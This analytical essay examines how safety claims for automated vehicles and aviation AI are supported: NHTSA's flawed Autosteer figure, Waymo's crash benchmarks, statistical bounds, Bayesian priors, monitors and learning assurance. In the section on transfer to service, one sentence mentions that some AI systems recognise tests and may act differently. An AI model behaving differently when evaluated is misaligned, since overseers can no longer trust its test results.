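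In a simple model, the crash rate is the rate of dangerous software errors multiplied by the share the driver misses. If the software makes such an error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in a thousand, there is one crash per million miles. Suppose an update cuts errors to one every 5,000 miles. The driver now sees so few errors that they pay less attention and miss one in a hundred. The crash rate doubles to two per million miles, even though the software has improved.

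IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising a driver assistance system leads to fatigue and that many drivers trust such systems too much. NHTSA later investigated whether Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance package, undermined the driver's supervision. A low crash rate among attentive early users may therefore not last when less careful people get the system. This problem is also relevant to Tesla's European application.

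A fairer test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on similar roads, with and without the system, and leave automatic emergency braking on in both cases. This would show whether supervised automation is safer than assisted manual driving, but not whether the software would be safe without a supervisor.

### The Autosteer statistic

In May 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA investigated and closed the case the following January without identifying a defect. Using data Tesla supplied on 43,781 cars, NHTSA (2017) wrote in its closing report that the rate of crashes in which an airbag opened had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane.

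The design had some merit. It compared Teslas with Teslas, which reduces the differences in vehicles and owners. It also counted all miles after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on, so using Autosteer only on easy roads could not make it look safer. (In the manual, Tesla told drivers to use it only on highways and to avoid city streets and construction zones.) But the agency published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles.

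Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the figures in February 2017. NHTSA refused because it thought disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The company sued and got the data 641 days after its request. It published its findings in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million, which is the reduction of almost 40 per cent. But the mileage data were flawed. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla apparently supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it, and often one or both were missing.

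NHTSA had no mileage reading from before Autosteer for 14,260 cars. It counted no miles for them in that period but kept their 15 airbag crashes. It also kept three crashes, without any miles, from cars it assumed had been sold with Autosteer installed. Without these 18 crashes, the crash rate before Autosteer falls to 1.05 per million miles and the reduction shrinks to 22 per cent.

Another 8,881 cars had both readings, but with a gap between them. The gaps total more than 58 million miles, which NHTSA assigned to neither period. If all of those miles came after installation, the reduction goes back up to about 38 per cent. If all of them came before, the crash rate rose by nearly half. An even split gives almost no change. Quality Control Systems found that the gaps were concentrated in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA missed a lot of early driving.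 The true split is unknown, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or neither.

Only 5,714 cars, 13 per cent of the total, had an exact mileage at installation. In these, airbag crashes rose by 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. There were 32 crashes before installation and 64 after, and if they are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4 to 143 per cent. Quality Control Systems doubted these data too, partly because its statistical model implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash. It also pointed out that the study left out any car scrapped before it could receive Autosteer. This omission would make the earlier period look safer than it was and could explain some of the rise.

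Even where the mileage data were good, other safety features confounded the comparison. Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, so some of the pre-Autosteer miles were driven without those features. NHTSA could have checked how much the crash rate changed over the same months in the same models without Autopilot, but it had not asked Tesla for data on those cars.

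Tesla replied, in Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, that the reanalysis had excluded all but 5,714 cars. This is a fair objection to treating the 59 per cent as Autosteer's effect, since the cars with complete records may not be typical. But it does not support the 40 per cent figure, because the other cars lack the mileage needed to calculate it. Peter Bishop of Adelard, a safety consultancy, concluded more modestly, quoted by Morgan (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, that if the analysis was right, Autosteer made "little or no difference". These data don't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

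NHTSA backed away from the figure after Tesla cited it following another fatal crash in March 2018. In May, the agency called its own analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). When the reanalysis appeared in 2019, NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the report "with interest". By then the figure had circulated for two years as a regulator's finding. A single table of crashes and miles, grouped by which odometer readings were available, would have exposed the problem in 2017.

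### Waymo's published comparison

Waymo publishes enough data for an outsider to examine its comparison in detail. Its headline result, reported in Fortune by Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, is 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. The company also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. According to its safety data page, the 82 per cent figure compares 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars with 3.77 for the human benchmark.

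Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in each area (Kusano and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). They match the vehicle types, road types and locations to Waymo's own, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate, because people do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's own injury count includes every crash in which anyone is reported hurt, whoever was at fault.

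IIHS made its own comparison, using 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counting only crashes serious enough for a person to report. It found a crash rate 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two sets of results agree less closely for individual cities.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: reduction in injury crashes | IIHS: reduction in police-reportable crashes |
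|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |

The IIHS figure for Austin rests on only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, which is too few to conclude much. For San Francisco, the studies cover different years and count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the IIHS result. Waymo's crash rate there is typical for the company, but the human benchmark is unusually high, at more than three times the Phoenix level.

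The overall reduction of 82 per cent therefore depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but 54 per cent of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be 73 per cent. With San Francisco but without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be 74 per cent, and without either it would still be 60 per cent. The benchmark would have to be too high by a factor of more than five to explain away the 82 per cent, whereas an error by a factor of about 1.6 would erase the Autosteer figure. The claim of a large benefit on city streets survives these checks, though the second digit of the percentage is unreliable.

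Some of the remaining doubts arise because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study happened with the car empty. Jang found that 28 per cent of serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers, and that about 42 per cent of this gap disappears when only occupied cars are counted.

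Empty trips can also make a per-mile comparison overstate the benefit. Suppose 40 per cent of a robotaxi's miles are empty and its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. An 82 per cent reduction per mile becomes a 70 per cent reduction per passenger mile (1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.6), because the service drives further to deliver the same journeys.

Waymo has also changed its definitions. Its release notes show that it began reading crash reports by hand to include injuries of unknown severity, which can only add to its own count, and that it introduced the geographic adjustment (Waymo, 2025). Later that year, it narrowed the main page to the most severe outcomes. Waymo documented the changes and had reasons for them, but a reviewer should still ask for the results under the old definitions, because a company that can revise its measure after seeing the data has some room to choose a flattering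 one.

The independent check may not last either. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and it does so voluntarily. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, calls its method of coding crash reports by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says the software keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

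### A good average and a new hazard

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and IIHS left them out too. A reviewer would want to confirm that Waymo's 271.3 million miles also exclude them, since easy freeway miles would lower its crash rate. Waymo began taking passengers onto Californian freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones, it paused freeway rides nationwide, then gradually resumed them from late July. Carscoops linked a June recall to the software's failure to detect a closed freeway.

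The corrective work did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

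Waymo says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they did not affect its crash rate or the 82 per cent figure. The department acted on a warning sign that a comparison of crashes cannot detect.

Even if the hazard had begun to injure people, the average might not have shown it. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo says it drives more than four million miles a week, which it equates to one fewer serious crash every eight days. At four million miles a week, the human benchmark predicts about 44 serious crashes a year, and Waymo's record predicts about two. If cars entering work zones also seriously injured one road worker every month, the total would rise to 14, and Waymo could still report 68 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

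Net benefit is the harm a system prevents minus the harm it adds, counted in the same unit over everyone it affects. In this invented case, the net benefit is large, at about 30 fewer serious crashes a year. A regulator that looked only at net benefit would let the cars keep running. That choice has some merit, because stopping the whole service would mean more people hurt. Road workers also benefit when they are off duty, since Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

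But the road worker did not choose the ride, and relies on drivers respecting the closure. Adding everything up also lets a company use benefits earned elsewhere to offset a fault it could fix. California avoided this trade-off by restricting freeway driving while still allowing driving on city streets, where the evidence of benefit comes from. When a regulator can separate the risky use from the beneficial one, it has little reason to offset one against the other.

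An applicant cannot always separate a device's benefit from the danger it adds. If a helicopter pilot looks out less because of a collision warning system, part of the added danger falls on people in other aircraft that have no such system. The European test of "at least an equivalent level of safety" does not specify whether the level has to hold for each group or only in total. An applicant can at least give the figures for each group separately and list the new kinds of incident that have not yet hurt anyone.

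## How much experience a claimed rate needs

Suppose the helicopter company flies its collision warning for 500,000 hours and no aircraft collides. This is only weak evidence that the warning works, because even if the warning did nothing and the old rate of two collisions per million hours still held, 37 per cent of such trials would have no collisions. A reviewer therefore needs to know the highest true rate that could plausibly result in no collisions over 500,000 hours.

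### The bound for zero events

Assume that events occur independently and at a constant rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If the rate is λ per hour and the exposure is *T* hours, the chance of seeing no events is

P(no events) = e^(−λT).

The higher the rate, the smaller this chance. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T.

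For the helicopter trial, the bound is 3 ÷ 500,000, or six collisions per million hours. That is three times the old rate, so the absence of collisions in the trial doesn't rule out that the warning doubled the collision rate.

By the same formula, the failure-free exposure needed to support a claim is 3 divided by the claimed rate. A claim of one failure in a billion flight hours needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them. The target is still a reasonable one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system meeting it would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

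The best-known calculation for road deaths is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release.

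Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, which adds up to 275 million miles in about sixteen months. But they drive those miles in public service, after regulators have approved it, so regulators can use this experience to decide whether to expand the service but didn't have it when they decided whether to let the service start.

Claims about more common events need less driving to support. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the requirement is 3.9 million miles, and at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, it is 1.6 million. This is a good reason to count crashes as well as deaths, though a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only if the two rates rise and fall together. A count of zero, such as the zero-collision claims for Tesla discussed later, means little until the reader knows how many miles were driven.

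### One or two events

When an event does occur, the bound rises. With one event, the reviewer looks for the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one has fallen to 5 per cent. Writing μ for the expected number of events, λT, that means solving

e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05,

which gives μ ≈ 4.74. For two events, the bracket becomes (1 + μ + μ²/2) and the answer is about 6.30.

| Events seen | 95% upper bound | Flight hours needed to support one failure per billion hours | Miles needed to support 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
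|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ T | 3.0 billion | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ T | 4.7 billion | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ T | 6.3 billion | 578 million |

One death therefore need not sink a case, but it raises the required driving by 58 per cent.

A regulator that insists on a record with no failures will reject many good systems. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car would have to be about 28 times safer than human drivers to have a 90 per cent chance. The regulator could instead require a longer trial that allows some failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that it is safer.

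Larger improvements are easier to detect. Suppose the helicopter trial ran for 10 million hours and the regulator accepted the warning if there were no more than 12 collisions. A useless device would pass about 4 per cent of the time, and one that halved collisions would pass 79 per cent. This is a reasonable test, but it requires the whole fleet to fly for two years with the device already installed.

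### Stopping at a favourable moment

These bounds hold only if the exposure was fixed before the trial began. Suppose a car kills people exactly as often as human drivers do, so that a fair test should pass it no more than 5 per cent of the time. The company plans to publish at 275 million miles if nobody has died, or, failing that, at 435 million if only one person has, or at 578 million if only two have. Each announcement would quote a correct bound from the table, but the company has a 9.4 per cent chance of getting to make one of them. If it could extend the trial indefinitely, the car would be certain to pass eventually, though the wait might be very long.

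A company can get a similar effect by choosing where the count starts. If a car crashes once per million miles on average, the longest of twenty successive gaps between crashes will average 3.6 million miles. If the company reports only that stretch, it gets an upper bound of 0.83 crashes per million miles, which is below the true rate. A press office that waits for a good run before announcing a milestone will produce this effect even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

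The remedy is for the company to register with the regulator, before the trial, when it will start and end and what will count as an event, and afterwards to submit all the exposure. If the company wants to look at the results early, it can use a statistical design that spreads the 5 per cent risk over several looks, though this makes the trial longer. Developers who test on simulated traffic scenarios must also decide when to stop, and Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite a recent call for firmer statistical rules for that decision.

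### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot support the strictest claims. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. An engineer testing a single copy could expect to wait over a million years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years.

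Even if engineers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, the testing needed can be impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed its first six bugs. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so removing each one helps less.

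Systems that act rarely and run quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, but flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, do not.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at one half. A 1,000-hour test without failure therefore justifies only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will be failure-free. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found the message still valid but said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, because what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence. Fast computers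 had made very long simulated tests practical. With such tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the software that marks each answer right or wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini describe how aviation's software guidance responded by prescribing good development practice instead of stating a failure probability, because available methods could not support one with enough confidence. The helicopter company wants to offer a number in return for less rigorous development. A few million flight hours could establish the benefit side of its claim. But if a software fault could also bring the aircraft down, nobody could show by counting failures that such faults are rare enough, and development rigour would be the main evidence left. The company is asking to weaken that evidence in exchange for a number that doesn't measure how rare those faults are.

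### Conservative Bayesian inference

A 95 per cent upper bound means that the test would catch a system with a worse rate at least 95 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. To state the chance that a system is safe enough, a reviewer has to use Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief held before the test (the prior) and updates it on the results. The applicant's design work can then count as evidence alongside the test miles.

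A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for so much detail. An analyst who picks a convenient curve adds undefended assumptions, which can decide the answer when failures are rare. Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example based on the American death rate for human drivers.

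The reviewer first states only the belief that the evidence can justify. In the example, before any road testing, this is 90 per cent confidence that the car has met its design goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. Here ε is the goal (1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles) and *p* is the rate the company wants to claim (1.09 per 100 million miles, the human rate).

Many priors fit that one statement, and the reviewer uses the one that gives the claim least support. This prior puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at the goal, because a clean record is less likely there than at any better rate. It puts the other 10 per cent just above *p*, where the car fails the claim but is more likely to have a clean record than at any worse rate.

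Finally, the reviewer updates on *n* miles without a death. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1 and become

9 × e^((p − ε)n).

For 95 per cent confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the exponential has to equal 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.11. This gives

n = ln(2.11) ÷ (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If the reviewer starts only 10 per cent confident, the same calculation gives 476 million miles.

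The saving comes from the prior. The 69 million miles raise the odds by a factor of only slightly more than two, and a reviewer who began at 95 per cent confidence would need no driving at all. Whoever presents such a calculation should therefore have to justify the 90 per cent prior more thoroughly than the 69 million miles. A track record is unlikely to justify that prior. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer who starts from ignorance and sees *n* successes in *n* similar projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Reaching 90 per cent would take eight earlier cars, all known to have met the goal, and establishing that for just one of them by counting deaths would take 27.5 billion miles.

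The method also cannot support a claim better than the design goal, however far the car drives without a death, because the starting belief contains no information about rates below that goal.

Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Once a death has occurred, the worst prior is one in which cars that met the goal almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest death rate the reviewer considers possible, which the example sets at one in 10^15 miles. If the lowest rate were one in 10^12, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. A company that blames the death on bad luck and asks for more testing should expect an argument about what the lowest rate should be.

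In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only in relation to a particular claim. The most pessimistic prior for a claim about the failure rate is not the most pessimistic for a prediction of failure-free miles, so an applicant who reuses it can get an optimistic answer from a calculation that looks careful. Salako and Muhammad add that small departures from independence between successive trials can have a large effect.

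Despite these problems, the method makes the reviewer write down how much of the confidence existed before the test. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers still sees claims of great safety that rest on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

### A monitor around the learned component

An applicant can accept these limits but argue that good design reduces what it has to show. *Design for Validation* recommends building a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. For a driverless car, engineers might put a small, conventionally written monitor beside the neural network. The monitor checks each planned movement against simple rules, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the plan breaks one. The network can then be fairly unreliable,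 provided the monitor catches its mistakes.

Suppose the network fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the monitor in one in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure in one situation in 10 million. The applicant would need about 30 million test situations without a joint failure to support that figure directly. It needs only 3,000 without a failure of the network and 30,000 without a failure of the monitor to support the two separate rates. Multiplying therefore avoids almost all the testing, but it is valid only if the failures are independent.

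The rule that always holds is

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the network has failed).

The last term equals the monitor's overall failure rate of one in 10,000 only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the monitor is as likely to fail when the network has failed as at any other time. Without independence, the reviewer can conclude from the two separate figures only that the joint rate is between zero and one in 10,000.

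Dependence can arise even if the network and the monitor share no parts. Suppose that all the failures occur in the hardest 1 per cent of situations, where the network fails one time in 10 and the monitor one time in 100. Their overall failure rates are still one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. But the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 100 times the product of the overall rates. For the helicopter, a backup that detects other aircraft's radio transponders shares no parts with a camera, yet both could miss a white glider without a transponder.

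When two channels share parts, one fault can disable both, which engineers call common-cause failure. For example, a monitor that gets its distances from the network's own camera cannot catch an object that the camera missed. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) trace a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, and they warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in systems whose other parts are duplicated.

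Experiments support this concern. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A short test might not reveal this. If versions fail individually once in 10,000 hours and together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An analyst who then assumed independence for a system of three versions would claim a failure probability of 3 in 100 million per hour, over 300 times too low.

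Backup channels can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus's diverse flight control systems have had enormous use with apparently no critical failure where the designers used diversity. However, that record does not provide a failure rate for a new system.

Littlewood and Rushby offer a multiplication that avoids the independence problem when the monitor is so simple that it may contain no dangerous design fault. The reviewer multiplies the network's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it contains such a fault. A perfect monitor never fails dangerously, and the reviewer assumes the worst case for an imperfect one, that it fails whenever the network does. Whether the monitor contains a fault doesn't depend on which situation comes up, so the two numbers can be multiplied even if some situations are harder than others. If the network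 fails once in 1,000 situations and the reviewer is 95 per cent sure that the monitor is perfect, the joint failure rate is at most one in 20,000.

This argument is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim than one in 10 million. To accept that figure, the reviewer would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the monitor is free of dangerous faults, including faults in the rules it enforces. Multiplying the two probabilities also requires knowing both values. If the reviewer is unsure of them, the doubts may be correlated, for example because the same team wrote the safety requirements for both channels. The chance that the argument itself is wrong, discussed in a later section, may also be larger than such a small result.

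In one real case of this kind, Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station, the reactor's protection system had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Its main channel, with about 100,000 lines of code, had a target of one in 1,000. If the two channels' failure rates are simply multiplied, the backup could fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers hard-wired the backup and made it much simpler, so it was at least plausible to claim that it was perfect. British nuclear guidance of the period also capped claims for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence.

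When a monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody can tell from the log alone whether braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad use an invented log of 50,000 decisions containing two needless interventions and two missed dangers. Two misses in 50,000 give an upper bound on the miss rate of about one in 7,900, which is too high to support a claimed rate of one in 10,000. The paper also shows that counting failures without separating the two types can make a system look more reliable than the evidence allows, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. Needless interventions matter too, because stopping suddenly on a fast road is dangerous.

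The most direct check on independence is to run the monitor on the situations in which the network failed. If the network has failed 300 times and the monitor caught every failure, the upper bound on the monitor's failure rate in those situations is 3 ÷ 300, or one in 100. Combined with the network's failure rate of one in 1,000, this supports a joint rate of one in 100,000. But at the network's failure rate, the company needs about 300,000 test situations to collect 300 failures, and 300,000 situations without a joint failure would have given the same bound without a separate argument about the monitor. The company could find failures faster by searching for them, but then it would have to show that the ones it found resemble those the car will meet on the road.

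## Whether test results carry over to service

A bound on a failure rate applies only to the conditions in which the company counted the failures. If the helicopter company flies its collision warning system for 3 million hours over flat farmland and the system misses nothing, the company has good evidence of how the system performs over flat farmland, but not over other terrain. Transfer is the inference from test results to performance in service.

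Test results may not carry over to service for several reasons. The test data may leave out conditions that the system will meet, or developers may have tuned the system on the same data they later used to test it. A simulator may not match real conditions. The company may have counted an event that does not track the harm, or may install a different version from the one it tested. Some recent AI systems can also recognise when they are being tested, and may act differently when they do.

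### Learning assurance

EASA's learning assurance deals with several of these problems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as everything developers do to be confident enough that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. EASA developed much of the idea in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software around neural networks. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project, whose main example was a camera system for detecting other aircraft, much like the helicopter company's.

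Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. Learning assurance extends the V into a W. In the first half, developers set requirements for the learned component, collect and label data, choose a training method, train the model and test it on data held back from training. In the second half, they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer, test the converted version and check it as part of the whole system. They also verify independently that the data met the requirements and were used correctly.

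None of this was binding in September 2026. EASA's guidance of March 2024 sets objectives and mostly leaves the choice of method to the applicant. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the programme. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a draft that extends the guidance to more techniques and to operations with no human present, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

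The joint American and European standard was still under development when EUROCAE (2026), the European partner, published its latest annual report. Applicants therefore had detailed objectives but no settled way to show they had met them.

### Coverage of the operating conditions

EASA asks the applicant to describe the operating conditions twice. The operational domain covers the whole system, for example daytime flight below a certain altitude. The operational design domain covers the learned component in finer detail, including image brightness and blur from vibration. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, as Werner and colleagues point out, so a reviewer needs to check which meaning a document uses. The component's range can be narrower than the system's. If the camera works only in light rain and the helicopter may fly in heavy rain, the applicant has to explain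 what protects the pilot when the rain is too heavy for the camera.

Test data are complete if they include every relevant condition, and representative if they include each one in the same proportion as in service. Suppose the camera misses 40 per cent of aircraft against low sun and 1 per cent otherwise. If low sun makes up 1 per cent of test encounters but 5 per cent of encounters in service, the measured miss rate is about 1.4 per cent, while the true rate in service is about 3 per cent.

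Even a representative test could mislead here, because pilots also see badly against low sun and collide more often in those conditions. If 40 per cent of collisions happen there, the camera would miss about 17 per cent of the aircraft that pilots hit (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01). The safety benefit depends on the miss rate weighted by collision risk, which an applicant who reports an average over all encounters hasn't calculated.

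One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide the conditions into cells and count the data points in each. Ten conditions with five ranges each give nearly 10 million cells, most of which will be empty. The landscape behind an aircraft can't be reduced to a few numbers, and EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background.

The MLEAP consortium, made up of three French organisations including Airbus Protect, spent two years testing methods of this kind for EASA. It tried them on aviation tasks such as collision avoidance for drones and spotting damage in photographs of aircraft. No method isolated completeness or representativeness from the other things that affect data quality. The consortium found the methods useful for organising an assessment, but called the information they give "fuzzy" and said it needs rigorous expert analysis.

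The reviewer is therefore better off asking for the results split by condition, with the number of test encounters in each, alongside records of the conditions in which the fleet flies. The counts matter because thirty low-sun encounters without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of 10 per cent. A common condition with hardly any tests or a dangerous condition with a high miss rate counts against the claim, even if the average is good. The same comparison is needed when a company uses driving data from one country to support a claim about another, as Tesla did in Europe with American data.

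### Keeping test data away from training

Data leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the developers or the model during training. The test score then partly measures memorisation. For safety-related systems, EASA wants a test set that shares no data point with the data used to train the model or to choose between candidate models. This condition is too weak for video, because two neighbouring frames count as different data points but show almost the same picture.

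In their work on a camera system that finds runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, Durand and colleagues never put images from the same landing into both the training and test sets. They also propose that a separate certification team hold the test images, run each model on them and return only the results. The team may tell developers what kinds of image the model failed on, but may not hand over the images.

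The developers deliberately trained the model on all 65 airports where the airline operated and called this "healthy" overfitting. That seems reasonable for an aircraft that will land only at those airports and their alternates, but good results there are weak evidence of how the model would perform at any other airport.

Leakage can also happen through repeated testing. A company might test 20 versions of a model on the same 10,000 images, each version with a true error rate of 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 0.8 per cent by luck. The company could then pick that version and report its score in good faith. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, and that the applicant may then need a new one.

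A log of every run on the test set would show how often this happened. The most direct check is to test the system on data that the reviewer chooses and the developers have never seen. If the error rate is higher on this data by more than chance would explain, either the original score was inflated or the conditions were different, and the applicant has to find out which.

### Generalisation bounds

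A generalisation bound limits how far the error rate in service can exceed the rate measured during development. EASA's guidance asks applicants to provide one. A classical version uses only the training data and the complexity of the model:

gap < √([d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)] ÷ N)

*N* is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The complexity *d*, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that models of this type could label in every possible way. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, trained on 100 million images, the formula allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 0.1 points would take about 17 trillion images.

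EASA acknowledges that generalisation bounds are often too loose for large networks. MLEAP tried some newer bounds and got precise results for moderately sized networks, but inconclusive results for deep ones. It also found that networks with better scores on some popular complexity measures generalise worse.

An applicant can avoid the problem of complexity by using a separate test set. For *n* independent samples drawn from the same conditions as service, Hoeffding's inequality gives

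P(true error rate exceeds measured rate by ε or more) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so

n = ln(20) ÷ (2ε²).

With a margin ε of 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, this comes to about 1.5 million samples.

The inequality requires 1.5 million samples because it holds for any error rate. An applicant whose error rate is around 1 per cent could reach the same margin with about 27,000 samples by using a method suited to low rates, and 3,000 samples without any error would put the rate below 0.1 per cent. A reviewer therefore has no reason to insist on 1.5 million. The more serious difficulty is that the samples must be independent. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 1.5 million frames in 14 hours of flying, but those frames are not independent, so they would not establish the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

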